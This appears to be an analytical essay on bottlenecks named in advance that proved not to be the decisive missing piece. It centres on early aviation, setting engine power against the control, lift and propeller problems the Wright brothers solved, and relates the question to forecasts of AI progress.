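# Bottlenecks Named in Advance That Proved Not to Be the Decisive Missing Piece

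## What does it mean to name a missing piece in advance and be wrong?

On 18 September 1901 Octave Chanute, president of the Western Society of Engineers, told its members that engineers studying flying machines had soon concluded that the one great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. His guest that evening, the bicycle maker Wilbur Wright, said that men already knew how to build good enough wings and engines, and that the only remaining problem was balancing and steering in the air. Wright (1901) predicted in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* that once this problem is solved, "the age of flying machines will have arrived."

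Informed people name a missing piece for most technologies that don't yet work. In the 1980s the American project Cyc set out to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that its founders thought computer programs lacked. Over the same decade Japan's Fifth Generation project relied on logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements from which the computer infers answers. Researchers now make similar claims about today's AI systems. Some of these diagnoses turn out right and some wrong, but it is hard to tell which, because two people who agree that "something was missing" can mean different things by it.

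### Bottlenecks, missing pieces, complements and substitutes

If a café's espresso machine makes 60 cups an hour and its staff could serve 100, the machine is the *bottleneck*, the input that limits what a system can do at a given time, so that improving it helps more than improving anything else. Hiring another waiter wouldn't increase the number of cups served. If the owner buys a second machine, the staff become the bottleneck.

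Now take a café that has not opened yet. It has staff, beans, a machine and a lease, but no electricity. Electricity is its *missing piece*, meaning a component whose arrival people expect to make a technology work when everything else is already good enough. A running café always has some bottleneck but may have no missing piece, so someone can name a bottleneck correctly and still be wrong to expect that relieving it will make the whole thing work.

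The espresso machine and the beans are *complements*, meaning that each is useless without the other. An electric grinder and a barista with a hand mill are *substitutes*, meaning that more of one makes up for less of the other. When a good substitute is available, people work around a shortage and it never becomes much of a bottleneck. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of economic models of AI systems that speed up AI research. They conclude that whether one input can hold back output depends on how complementary the inputs are.

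Economists express the degree of complementarity as a single number. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider two inputs to AI research: compute, meaning the amount of calculation available to train or run an AI system ($K$), and the thinking that researchers do ($L$). They combine the two in a standard formula for research effort:

$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

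Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If the two have equal weight and both start at 1, output is also 1. With $\sigma = 2$, ten times the thinking raises output to about 4.3 and a hundred times raises it to about 30, with no ceiling. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the same increases raise output to only 1.8 and 1.98, and no amount of thinking doubles it. Once thinking has grown tenfold in this second case, compute is the bottleneck in the exact sense that 1% more of it adds about 0.91% to output, while 1% more thinking adds about 0.09%.

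It is hard to tell which case one is in. Whitfill and Wu fitted the formula to 27 firm-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the firms' research spending shifted towards it. When Whitfill and Wu counted compute as raw calculation, they estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which makes the inputs strong substitutes. They then counted experiments near the size of the largest current models instead, reasoning that research on bigger models needs bigger trials. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. Neither estimate deserves much trust, since Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm in every year used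 a third as much compute for research as for training. Still, competent people can evidently disagree about whether the same data show a bottleneck, because they count the input differently.

Bottlenecks also change over time. *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks* (Hannah and Eisenhardt, 2016) traces them to one component falling behind its complements. Its examples include batteries for electric cars and affordable consumer loans for home solar power in the United States. An engineer could not have identified the need for loans by inspecting a solar panel.

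The historian Thomas Hughes called a lagging component a "reverse salient". Rough Type's *Reverse salients* explains that he took the term from the military, where it means a section of an advancing force that has fallen behind the front. Progress resumes when somebody fixes the lagging component, until another one forms. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) gives an example in which engineers created a reverse salient by improving everything around it. Nobody would have listed the compass among the defects of a wooden sailing ship, but shipbuilders then replaced wooden hulls with iron and put electric motors aboard, and the magnetism of both threw off the compass. Longer-range guns then turned small errors of bearing into large misses. Elmer Sperry and other inventors responded with the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not disturb.

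Firms can make money by identifying bottlenecks correctly. Clough, writing on business strategy, describes a bottleneck as the component whose performance, or rate of improvement, sets the technological frontier for the whole system. Baldwin (2014), in *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities*, argues that firms create and capture value at these points.

### Necessary, hardest, last

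Someone who says that a technology lacks X may mean that X is necessary, that X is the hardest part, or that X is the last missing part. People often confuse these claims, which causes much of the later disagreement over who was right.

Chanute distinguished better than most between a problem that is necessary to solve, the hardest problem and the last one remaining. In the *Conclusion* of his 1894 book *Progress in Flying Machines*, he listed ten problems, from the supporting power of air to landing safely, and said that an inventor would have to combine solutions to all of them. He thought people had been right to consider the motor the hardest. But steam engines had recently become light enough to make a beginning, and he judged equilibrium the hardest of the problems that remained. He also counted materials, taking off and landing as unsolved, and didn't claim that equilibrium would be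 the last problem solved.

In a later account, Chanute added that equilibrium was the first problem to solve, and that fitting a motor to a full-sized machine before then would be premature. This advice about sequence leaves open whether the motor is harder to build, and it is compatible with the motor being the last part an inventor adds.

Wright's 1901 claim was stronger than anything in Chanute's list, because he said that one feature remained and that all other difficulties were minor.

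The three claims call for different evidence. To refute "necessary", we need a version of the technology that works without the component. To assess "hardest", we compare the time and effort people spent on each part. Only "last" implies that the technology will work once someone supplies the component and changes nothing else. If it does work, the component is *decisive*.

Which piece is decisive depends partly on the order in which the pieces arrive. When several pieces are all needed, the last to arrive completes the set and looks decisive. An engineer who named one missing piece and another who named a different one a decade later may therefore both have been right.

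### Four ways to be wrong

A diagnosis can fail in at least four ways, and the café will do for all of them.

1. *The component was not needed.* The owner insists that no café can open without a pastry chef. It opens, buys in its croissants and does well. Usually in such cases somebody has found a substitute.

2. *The component was needed but was not the last thing lacking.* The owner waits for the espresso machine. It arrives, it works, and the café still cannot open because the water pressure is too low; a plumber fixes that and the doors open. The owner was right that a café needs the machine and wrong about what would happen on the day it came.

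3. *The gap was real but the remedy failed.* The café does lack hot water, and the owner buys a row of kettles that blow the fuses. This is *right gap, wrong remedy*: seeing correctly what is lacking but backing a means of supplying it that does not work. The blown fuses are no evidence that the café had enough hot water.

4. *It was one of several gaps.* Machine, staff and licence are all missing or half-ready, and no single delivery will open the doors. Nobody can point to a last piece, because the café starts to work only when several things have improved together.

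A component that was not the last one missing is hard to distinguish from one that was among several gaps, because the number of gaps depends on how finely one divides the parts. If the wiring, plumbing and gas are grouped as "the fit-out", three gaps become one. A single diagnosis can also be wrong in more than one way. For example, someone can name a real gap but back a poor remedy for it and overlook a second gap.

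The verdict "right gap, wrong remedy" needs the most care because it can excuse almost any failed prediction. If the kettles don't help, the café owner can say the real diagnosis was "insufficient hot water", then broaden it to "insufficient equipment", and finally to "the café was not ready", which no evidence could contradict. The verdict is fair only if the person stated the gap separately from the remedy when making the prediction.

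### The test

We can settle these cases, or at least explain why one remains unsettled, with four pieces of evidence: a dated statement, a named remedy, what happened when someone supplied that remedy, and what finally worked.

A component counts as *named in advance* only if somebody stated the gap in a dated source before anyone knew the outcome. This requirement guards against hindsight, since later recollections are less reliable. Chanute's remarks of 1901 are good evidence of what he thought that evening, but weaker evidence of what other engineers had thought fifteen years before. What those engineers wrote at the time would be better evidence of their views.

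The remedy has to be something a person could deliver. "Better engines" does not qualify, because engines were always getting better. Chanute's 1894 estimate was much more useful because it included a quantity to check. He saw a possibility of success with motors weighing 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower, provided that inventors also solved the remaining problems. That proviso shows that he was not calling the motor decisive.

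Most disputes are about what happened when the remedy arrived. Hardly anyone supplies one component while holding the others fixed, so the condition "with the rest as it then stood" is seldom tested cleanly. The informative cases are those in which the remedy came in full while the other components lagged, or in which a rival succeeded with much less of it. Often the remedy comes late or only in part, and its defenders reply that nobody gave it a proper trial. Sometimes they are right, and the diagnosis is then untested rather than wrong. Their reply is more convincing if they said beforehand how much of the remedy would be enough.

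A later success shows that a named bottleneck wasn't decisive only if it achieves what the person who named it wanted. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider builder, made some two thousand flights powered by gravity, which, as Wright remarked, meant starting at the top of a hill and coming down. Gravity was an excellent substitute for an engine for practising balance, but useless for travelling somewhere. A later success can also mislead when it combines several improvements. If the machine that works has better engines, wings and controls than its predecessors, its success alone doesn't show which of these was decisive, and one has to examine the earlier machines that had some of them and failed.

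### Why the question matters for AI

If AI systems lack only one component, whoever supplies it could raise capability abruptly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a *discontinuity* as an advance far above what past progress would lead one to expect, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. A jump in computer chess ratings in 2007 came to a little over five years. One argument that AI Impacts reviews and finds weak is that intelligence is a simple algorithm, so if nobody has found it yet, finding it might bring a jump.

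The last piece can be small. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki entry on the argument, distinguishes a "secret sauce", a major conceptual breakthrough, from a "missing gear", which may be small and still produce a jump. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. A disproportionate loss like this is expected when a machine's parts are complements.

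Complements can just as well imply slow progress, though. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links limit economic growth, so the large gains must wait until AI has taken over the vast majority of them. Researchers also disagree about what the bottlenecks are. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and several uses of compute as possible bottlenecks in AI progress, and they cite both sides on data: some expect a shortage of good data to hold capabilities back, while others think most improvements in algorithms let developers do more with the data they have, which would make better algorithms a substitute for data. People who expect a jump and people who expect a long wait can therefore agree that the parts are complementary and differ only over how many are still missing. A new part changes a great deal at once if it was the only one missing, but if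 eight are missing, the first seven to arrive may change very little.

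## What did would-be aviators think was missing, and what did the Wright brothers find?

In 1901, Chanute gave figures for how quickly the great obstacle of engine weight had been shrinking. In the introduction printed with Wright's lecture, he recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine, the marine engine, weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and a locomotive 200. Builders had since reduced steam engines to 10 pounds per horsepower and gas engines to between 12½ and 15. (This measure is the inverse of the *power-to-weight ratio*, so lower is better.) The best steam engine now weighed a sixth as much for its power, but nobody was flying yet.

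### The programmes built around power

In October 1891, Hiram Maxim, who had grown rich from the machine gun, published "Aerial Navigation: The Power Required" in *The Century Magazine*. According to RR Auction's description of a surviving draft, he began with observations of birds and insects, then worked out the forces involved. He then designed a machine around his estimates. In *Natural and Artificial Flight*, Maxim says he meant it to weigh about 5,000 pounds without men, water or fuel, and expected about 250 horsepower to drive it at 35 miles an hour.

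In 1891 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, also reported measurements of the power needed to hold up flat plates as they moved through the air. He had fixed the plates to a whirling table, a long arm that swings them in a circle. At roughly 40 miles an hour and a slope of 2°, one horsepower carried about 200 pounds. At a slope of 45°, it carried only 15 pounds.

*Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight, Parts I and II* points out that the arm forces a plate to travel level at a fixed angle, which a free machine has to manage for itself. Langley was fairly certain that nobody would get anything like 200 pounds in real flight. Even in 1891 he had declined to call flight practically possible without qualification, because no one yet knew how to guide a machine through the air.

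So he didn't believe that the engine was all that was missing, yet he organized his work as if everything else could wait for it. His assistant Charles Manly, who wrote the second part of the memoir, says their experiments with models had shown the engine to be "the greatest difficulty". That was published in 1911, long after the outcome was known, so what Langley did in 1898 is better evidence. Before he would agree to build a man-carrying machine for the US War Department, he looked for a builder who would promise a 12-horsepower engine weighing no more than 100 pounds. The first builder proved unreliable, and in December 1898 Langley signed a contract with Stephen Balzer of New York for delivery by the end of February 1899. In the end, Manly himself built the engine that went into the machine, finishing it in December 1901.

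### What happened to the powered machines

Clément Ader, a French electrical inventor, built three full-sized aircraft. Historians usually date the trial of the second to October 1890. Chanute, writing in The Popular Science Monthly (1904), listed it under 1891 and said only that the first two gave "doubtful results". The third, of 1897, cost the French War Department about $100,000. It weighed 1,100 pounds, and its steam engine produced 40 horsepower and weighed about 7 pounds per horsepower, lower than any figure on Chanute's 1901 list. French army officers supervised the test and found the machine's balance so defective that the department refused further funding.

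Maxim's trial, which Ptak (2020) dates to 31 July 1894, was more spectacular. Many of the machine's original parts had turned out too weak, and replacing them had added about 2,000 pounds. Chanute gives the total weight as 8,000 pounds. The steam plant delivered 363 horsepower. The machine ran along a railway track, with a second pair of rails above to stop it from rising too far. The wings carried its whole weight at 36 miles an hour. On the last run, the lift bent the rear axles, and one of the front wheels tore up about 100 feet of the upper track. When the steam was off, the machine dropped to the ground and broke.

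Maxim had shown that a large enough engine could get almost anything off the ground. A writer in The Spectator recognized this a few weeks later, remarking that engineers had to make up for what they lacked in mechanical contrivance with "an excess of force". Maxim admitted that driving the machine through the air took much more power than he had expected.

Langley's team gave far more thought to balance than Maxim seems to have, judging by his trial. On 6 May 1896 one of Langley's steam-driven models flew over half a mile with nobody aboard to correct it. A tail devised by Alphonse Pénaud, a French inventor of toy aeroplanes, kept it level. The tail is angled to meet the air edge-on when the machine is level. If the nose drops, air strikes the tail's upper surface and pushes the tail down, which brings the nose up again. If the nose rises, the reverse happens.

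Manly explains that a pilot could learn to balance the machine by hand, but the team kept this automatic balance because a moment's inattention might kill him while he was still learning. They gave him a wheel that could override the tail and hoped he would seldom need it. They expected the first launches to fail, so they planned to use a dummy in the pilot's place, but by 1903 the project had lost so much time that Manly went aboard himself.

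The machine weighed 850 pounds with its pilot. Manly's petrol engine later ran for ten hours at a stretch, three times, at a steady 52.4 horsepower. On 7 October 1903 a launching car carried the machine along 60 feet of track on top of a houseboat in the Potomac, and the machine plunged straight into the river. Manly had turned the tail as far as it would go, without effect. He told the press that the balancing, which they had based on the models, had "proved to be incorrect". Langley soon withdrew this explanation, after his foreman found that a post under the front of the frame had caught on the launching car and dragged the nose down. They tried again on 8 December, at dusk, in a gusty wind and among floating ice. The rear of the machine hit the launching car, the tail and rear wings broke up, and the machine reared up to vertical and fell on its back. They had no money for a third attempt.

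In March 1904 Chanute wrote in The Popular Science Monthly that all three inventors had failed "simply because their apparatus did not possess the required stability", and that they might have flown if their machines had been balanced and strong enough.

This verdict seems too confident. Chanute had been calling equilibrium the hardest remaining problem for a decade, and when he gave the verdict he knew that the Wrights had flown. Ader's machine fits his account best. Maxim's was clear of its rails for a moment at most, which is hardly a test of stability, or even of flight. Langley remarked, without naming anyone, that a machine lifting against an overhead track proves nothing about real flying. Langley's own machine never got far enough to show whether it would balance, and Chanute conceded in the same article that the launching gear seemed to be at fault.

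The trials are much better evidence that the motor was not the last missing part. Ader and Manly had engines lighter for their power than any on Chanute's list, and Maxim's machine had enough power to wreck its track. Adding a strong, light engine to the other parts as they then stood did not produce a flying machine. Langley's defenders can reply that his machine never had a fair trial, and people tried to settle that point with tests in 1914. Maxim didn't accept the conclusion at all, and in *The New Maxim Aeroplane* (1910) he maintained that recent flying machines differed little from his old one except in size and kind of motive power.

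### How the Wrights controlled their machine

Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that the problems of wings and engines were largely solved, but that balancing and steering were not. His evidence was evidently Maxim's machine, which had lifted its own 8,000 pounds in 1894 (the printed lecture mistakenly says 1884). Wright also estimated from his glider's performance that a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would be enough to keep a man in the air. That is about 17 pounds per horsepower, and by Chanute's figures builders were already making engines that weighed less for their power.

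Nobody had enough practice at flying. Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot until then, had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, by the brothers' reckoning. A cyclist with that little practice, in ten-second bits, would not be safe in city traffic. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights describe two schools of aviation. Langley and Maxim put power first, while Lilienthal and Chanute began with gliding. The brothers joined the second school, partly out of impatience with people who mounted expensive machinery on "wings which no one knew how to manage".

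An aircraft can pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing up, the other down) and yaw (nose left or right). Lilienthal corrected all three by swinging his body. The Wrights thought this could never work for a large machine, because a pilot's weight and reach are fixed while the forces disturbing his balance grow with wing size and wind speed. They wanted the correcting force to come from the wind too, so that it would grow at the same rate.

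They also rejected automatic balance, which Langley relied on. The usual way to stop an aircraft from rolling was to set the wings in a shallow V. This brings a machine back to level in calm air, but it also tends to keep it rocking, and the brothers judged it useless in wind. So they deliberately built a glider that would not right itself and gave the pilot the means to do so. The disagreement matters for judging Langley because both camps saw that balance was lacking but backed different ways of supplying it.

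To control pitch, the pilot tilted a small horizontal surface in front of the wings. Roll was harder to control. The glider had two wings, one above the other, in a wire-braced frame, and the pilot could twist the whole structure so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, a technique called wing-warping. The steeper side should get more lift and rise, and it did when the brothers flew the glider as a kite.

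In free flight in 1901, the steeper wing sometimes sank instead of rising, and the machine turned the wrong way. The brothers worked out that the steeper wing also meets more resistance, which slows it down. Lift depends on the square of the speed, so a wing that slows enough loses more lift than its steeper angle gains. The problem hadn't shown up in a tethered kite because the same wind blows over both its wings.

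They tried a fixed upright fin at the back, which made the machine "absolutely dangerous". When the machine slid sideways towards its low wing, air struck the side of the fin and swung the nose towards that wing, which slowed the wing further and made it drop more. They solved this by making the fin a movable rudder and working it together with the warping. If the left wing is at the steeper angle and drags, the rudder pushes the nose to the right, so both wings keep about the same speed and the left one rises as it should. With roll and yaw linked, the pilot could level the wings or bank them into a turn.

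Wilbur Wright had identified the right problem when he gave his lecture, but he was still missing a necessary part of this solution. One of the conclusions he listed at the end was that a flying machine can safely do without tails, vertical or horizontal.

The rudder did not solve every control problem. In September and October 1902 the brothers made nearly 1,000 glides, some in winds of up to 36 miles an hour, and thought they had mastered balance. But when they began flying a powered machine in circles in 1904, it sometimes rolled over sideways in a turn whatever the pilot did. During one flight in 1905 it veered into a thorn tree. They did not fully fix the problem until the end of September 1905. Wilbur had predicted that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone had worked out balance and steering, but the brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903, almost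 two years before they had fully done so.

### The wings were not solved either

The more serious flaw in the 1901 diagnosis was the claim that men already knew how to build wings. Wright's revised print version of the same lecture contains the evidence against that claim.

To predict the lift of a wing, the brothers multiplied four numbers:

$$L = k \, S \, V^2 \, c$$

Here $L$ is the lift in pounds, $S$ the wing area in square feet and $V$ the wind speed in miles an hour. The constant $k$, known as Smeaton's coefficient, gives the pressure on a flat plate facing the wind, and the accepted value was 0.005. The last factor, $c$, is the fraction of that pressure which a curved wing gets at a given angle. Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 at 3°. The 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, so in a wind of 17 miles an hour it should have lifted

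$$0.005 \times 308 \times 17^2 \times 0.545 \approx 243 \text{ pounds},$$

which is just what was needed, since machine and pilot together weighed 240.

In fact the glider could not hold up even its own 100 pounds at that angle. Its lift was "scarcely one-third" of the calculated value. The brothers tested a small sealed surface against an unsealed one to see whether air was leaking through the cloth, and found no difference. Wright thought their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, Smeaton's coefficient was at least 20% too large, and Lilienthal's fraction was nearly 50% too large. With all three corrections, the formula gives about 100 pounds instead of 243. He attributed some of the remaining shortfall to interference between the upper and lower wings.

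The books had misled them about balance too. The lift on a wing acts as if it were concentrated at one point, the centre of pressure. The brothers had designed their front control surface on the assumption that this point keeps moving forward as the angle between the wing and the wind decreases. The 1901 glider, which had more deeply curved wings than the one before it, needed four times as much movement of the front surface and still handled worse. To find out why, they took off the upper wing and flew it alone on cords. It pulled upwards in light winds but downwards in strong winds, which pressed it to a smaller angle. So at small angles the centre of pressure was moving backwards, and the front surface was adding to the disturbance it was meant to cancel. Bracing the ribs to make the curve shallower restored control, so evidently the brothers could not solve the problem of balance separately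 from the design of the wings.

After this they stopped trusting published figures, and over the winter they measured lift for themselves in a wind tunnel, a box through which a fan blew air past small model wings. Wright and Wright report measuring nearly 50 shapes at 2½° intervals from 0 to 45°. They nearly threw out their own data because a square plate got more pressure at 30° than at 45°, contrary to all earlier measurements.

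To check this, they made a weather vane with two flat plates set 80° apart, like a V pointing into the wind. The vane should point straight upwind if the old figures were right, but if theirs were right, any small turn would push it further round, until one plate stood at about 30° to the wind and the other at about 50°. The vane turned as their figures implied. They designed their 1902 glider from the new tables, and it flew as calculated.

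Wilbur had some reason to think the wings needed no more work, since Maxim's and Ader's machines had lifted heavy loads. But Maxim's machine had 363 horsepower, enough to get off the ground even on poor wings, and this excess power was partly why the wings looked finished.

### Propellers, and a mediocre engine

The brothers expected the propellers to be easy to design. They planned to use marine engineers' theory with their own figures for air. But as far as they could learn, marine engineers had only rules of thumb, and nobody could say exactly how a screw propeller worked, even after a century of use.

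So the Wrights had to develop a theory of propellers. They treated a blade as a wing travelling in a spiral, which let them apply their wind-tunnel tables to it. This was difficult because the machine moves forward, the air moves backward and the blade moves sideways all at once, and each motion affects the others. The brothers argued about it for months, and more than once they persuaded each other, swapped sides and still disagreed. They designed their propellers entirely from calculation, and these turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work. By their account that was about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed, which would put the earlier propellers at about 50%.

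Then they needed an engine. They wrote to car and motor builders asking for one that produced 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. Most replied that they were too busy. One firm offered a 135-pound motor that it rated at 8 horsepower, but it had only one cylinder, and the brothers didn't believe the rating. They decided to build an engine themselves with Charles Taylor, who did the machine work in their shop. Six weeks after starting the design, they had a rough version running on the bench. The finished engine produced 16 horsepower for a few seconds but dropped to 12 by the end of a minute. They later learned that this was less than half of what an engine of its size should have produced.

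Manly's engine was far better, with more than four times the power of the Wrights' engine for about the same weight. It weighed 207 pounds with its flywheels, ignition, radiator and cooling water, and the bare engine weighed 124. The Wrights had planned for theirs to weigh no more than 200 pounds with all accessories.

On 14 December 1903 Wilbur took off from a sloping track, let the nose rise too far and came down after 3½ seconds. Three days later the brothers made four flights from level ground into a strong wind. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet over the ground.

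| Machine | Weight (lb) | Power (hp) | Pounds carried per hp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 8,000 | 363 | 22 | Lifted, tore up its upper track and broke |
| Ader, 1897 | 1,100 | 40 | 27 | Army supervisors found its balance defective |
| Langley and Manly, 1903 | 850 | 52 | 16 | Two failed launches |
| Wright brothers, 1903 | about 750 | 12 | about 62 | Four flights |

The Wrights' machine flew even though each horsepower had to carry more than twice as much weight as in any of the three earlier machines. Their experience also suggests why "how light must the motor be?" had no fixed answer in 1891. The answer depends on the wings and propellers, and better ones can substitute for engine power up to a point. With propellers like Maxim's or Langley's, the Wrights would have needed about 16 horsepower to get the same useful work, which their engine could sustain for only a few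 seconds.

Flight still required an engine, and progress in engines may, as some people argue, have determined the decade in which it became possible. But nobody could have predicted success by watching engines alone. Manly had about 40 horsepower on the test bench in the spring of 1902, before the Wrights had written to the motor builders, and Maxim had nine times as much in 1894.

Wilbur Wright's diagnosis was much better than the one it replaced. He was right that balance and steering stood in the way and that an ordinary engine would do, but wrong that everything else was minor. Between the lecture and the first powered flight, the brothers had to replace the published lift tables, put back a tail that he had recommended leaving off, and figure out how propellers work. Control was one of several gaps, and the brothers filled most of the others so soon afterwards, and so largely by themselves,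 that those gaps are easy to forget.

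## Did engine power still decide when flight became possible?

The Wrights' engine was mediocre for 1903 but would have been exceptional in the 1880s. Plane & Pilot's *Wright Flyer* gives its weight as 180 pounds and its power as 12 horsepower, or 15 pounds per horsepower. By Chanute's account, the lightest steam engine of about 1886 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. So the people who called the motor the great obstacle may have been right about their own time, even if engines had stopped being the obstacle before anyone flew.

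Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, goes further. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), imagines a forecaster of the late 1800s who expects flying machines once engines match bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio, with a few more years to work out the details. An opponent replies that nobody knows what the key variables are, since nobody can even explain how birds soar or steer. Kokotajlo then plots the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time, and the first flight falls close to the point where they reach the level of bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but not in which decade. (He wrote the essay as an argument about AI, where computing power takes the engine's place.)

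### How good is the graph?

Kokotajlo says he started from a hunch, looked up the Wrights' motor halfway through his first draft, and then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect more data for the graph. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. For most of the steam engines, he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine was about half that weight. The bird figure comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that these limitations matter much. He thinks someone would probably have mentioned an engine far better than its rivals, and that the graph would look about the same if bird muscle were twice or half as powerful.

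An error in the figure for bird muscle might leave the graph looking the same, but it would change the date when engines matched birds. By Chanute's figures, the best steam engine became six times lighter for its power in fifteen years, so its weight per horsepower halved roughly every six years. An error of a factor of two in the bird figure would therefore move the date by about six years, which is also the time between Ader's failed trial in 1897 and the Wrights' first powered flights. If the Wrights' motor roughly matched bird muscle, Ader's steam engine, at about 7 pounds per horsepower, had already surpassed it by a factor of two.

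Kokotajlo also counts his hunch as a successful prediction, but he already knew when flight had arrived, so he didn't name the bottleneck in advance. Other benchmarks taken from birds would have failed. As he says, aeroplanes never needed anything like a bird's energy efficiency. The graph would be much stronger evidence if somebody had drawn it in 1890 and extended the line.

Kokotajlo's argument about the mechanism is more convincing. He claims that surplus power lets many more designs work, so inventors need fewer insights to find one. If engines were 100 times as powerful for their weight, he suggests, someone could fly a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity, a rotor on each tip and a small swivelling propeller for steering. He doesn't claim that extra power would rescue a bad design, and he says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not work even with an engine 100 times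 as powerful.

### How much power does flight take?

In steady level flight the wings lift exactly the weight of the machine. The *lift-to-drag ratio* is the number of pounds a machine lifts for each pound of air resistance, so a machine of weight $W$ has to overcome a drag of $W$ divided by that ratio. Multiplying the drag by the speed $V$ gives the useful power. The engine has to supply more than this, because the propeller wastes part of what it receives:

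$$P = \frac{W \, V}{375 \, (L/D) \, \eta}$$

Here $L/D$ is the lift-to-drag ratio and $\eta$ is the fraction of the engine's power that the propellers turn into useful work. The 375 converts pounds and miles an hour into horsepower. The Wrights did a similar calculation. According to NASA, they worked out the power for their 1903 machine from their own drag measurements.

The machine weighed 750 pounds with its pilot. Kochersberger, in *Reflections on the Wright Experience*, a set of slides on building and testing a replica, gives wind-tunnel results for it at 28 miles an hour, which is a reasonable flying speed. He also puts the lift-to-drag ratio of the brothers' 1902 glider at 7, up from 5 for the glider before it. With the Wrights' own figure of 66% for the propellers, the engine had to supply

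$$\frac{750 \times 28}{375 \times 7 \times 0.66} \approx 12.1 \text{ horsepower}.$$

Their engine gave about 12 horsepower once it had warmed up. The match is partly luck, because the glider's ratio is only a stand-in for that of the powered machine, which had extra drag from its engine and chains but flew close to the ground, where wings lift better. A ratio of 6 would raise the power needed to 14 horsepower. The propeller figure is uncertain too. A post on a pilots' forum, *The much celebrated 66% efficiency of the 1903 propellers not confirmed*, says that in March 1903 the brothers calculated, but had not measured, the 66% they needed to get 90 pounds of thrust at 24 miles an hour from 8.73 horsepower. When they ran the propellers on the ground at Kitty Hawk, the thrust was 120 to 130 pounds, according to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company's *1903 Wright Propellers*. The drag in the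 sum above is 107 pounds, so the figures are at least consistent.

With half the lift-to-drag ratio, the machine would have needed 24 horsepower. If its propellers had also been only 50% efficient, about what the brothers credited to Maxim and Langley, it would have needed 32. Even the small improvement in the ratio from 5 to 7 mattered, because at 5 the machine would have needed 17 horsepower, more than their engine could produce even in its first few seconds.

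These sums still understate the value of good wings, because a bigger engine is also heavier. At 12 horsepower, each horsepower carried 62.5 pounds, of which 15 were the engine itself. Everything else, including the pilot, weighed 570 pounds. If an engine weighs $m$ pounds per horsepower, the power needed to carry the rest at the same speed is

$$P = \frac{570}{62.5 - m}$$

and halving the lift-to-drag ratio replaces 62.5 with 31.25.

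| Engine | Pounds per hp | Power needed with the Flyer's wings | Power needed with half the lift-to-drag ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest steam engine, about 1886 | 60 | 228 hp | Cannot fly |
| Wrights' engine, 1903 | 15 | 12 hp | 35 hp |
| Best steam engine, 1901 | 10 | 11 hp | 27 hp |
| Manly's engine with accessories, 1903 | 4 | 10 hp | 21 hp |

The table supports Kokotajlo in two ways. First, a machine with the steam engine of 1886 would have needed 228 horsepower from a plant weighing over six tons, which no wing of the Flyer's size could lift. Flying with such an engine would have required wings about twice as good as the ones the Wrights eventually developed. Second, with an engine as light as Manly's, an inventor could have flown with wings half as good as the Wrights', using less than half the power that engine actually produced. Over this range, better wings could make up for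 a heavier engine, and vice versa.

### Could more power have made up for poor control?

The equation doesn't include control. A machine can have all the power it needs and still roll over and crash, so the failures of Maxim and Langley are consistent with the calculation, though they contradict the idea that the engine was the last missing piece. Kokotajlo can accept this, because he claims that control was also necessary but was too easy a problem to delay flight for long once engines were good enough.

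Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, an engineer's analysis of how their machines behaved, partly disagrees. He says that recent engines had "practically solved" the problem of power by the end of the 19th century, but that the gap between existing knowledge and a practical aeroplane was wider than most people realized, and that only the Wrights saw how much of the control problem remained. They solved only part of it. When something disturbed the 1903 machine, its pitch error doubled in about 0.6 seconds, barely longer than an average person's reaction time.

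More speed wouldn't have helped the pilot. Ken Hyde's team built and flew a replica and found that it was controllable only between 22 and 30 miles an hour, as AVweb reports in *A “Spooky” Parallel*. But surplus power could have carried ballast. Culick estimates that ballast at the front, weighing nearly 40% as much as the machine, would have moved the centre of gravity forward to the leading edge of the wing and removed most of the instability in pitch. On the same wings, a machine 40% heavier has to fly about 18% faster and needs about 66% more power. That comes to 20 horsepower, which was more than the Wrights had but within the capacity of Manly's engine.

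Here power could have substituted for some of the pilot's skill, as Kokotajlo suggests, but the inventor would still have had to know where to put the ballast. Culick notes that none of the pioneers, including the Wrights, wrote down the equation for balance in pitch. Similarly, the designer of Kokotajlo's imaginary U-shaped craft would have enormous power but would still need a way to keep it level. A low centre of gravity steadies a pendulum because the pivot is fixed, but rotors attached to a frame tilt with it, so their thrust doesn't pull the craft upright.

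### Does fusion show the opposite?

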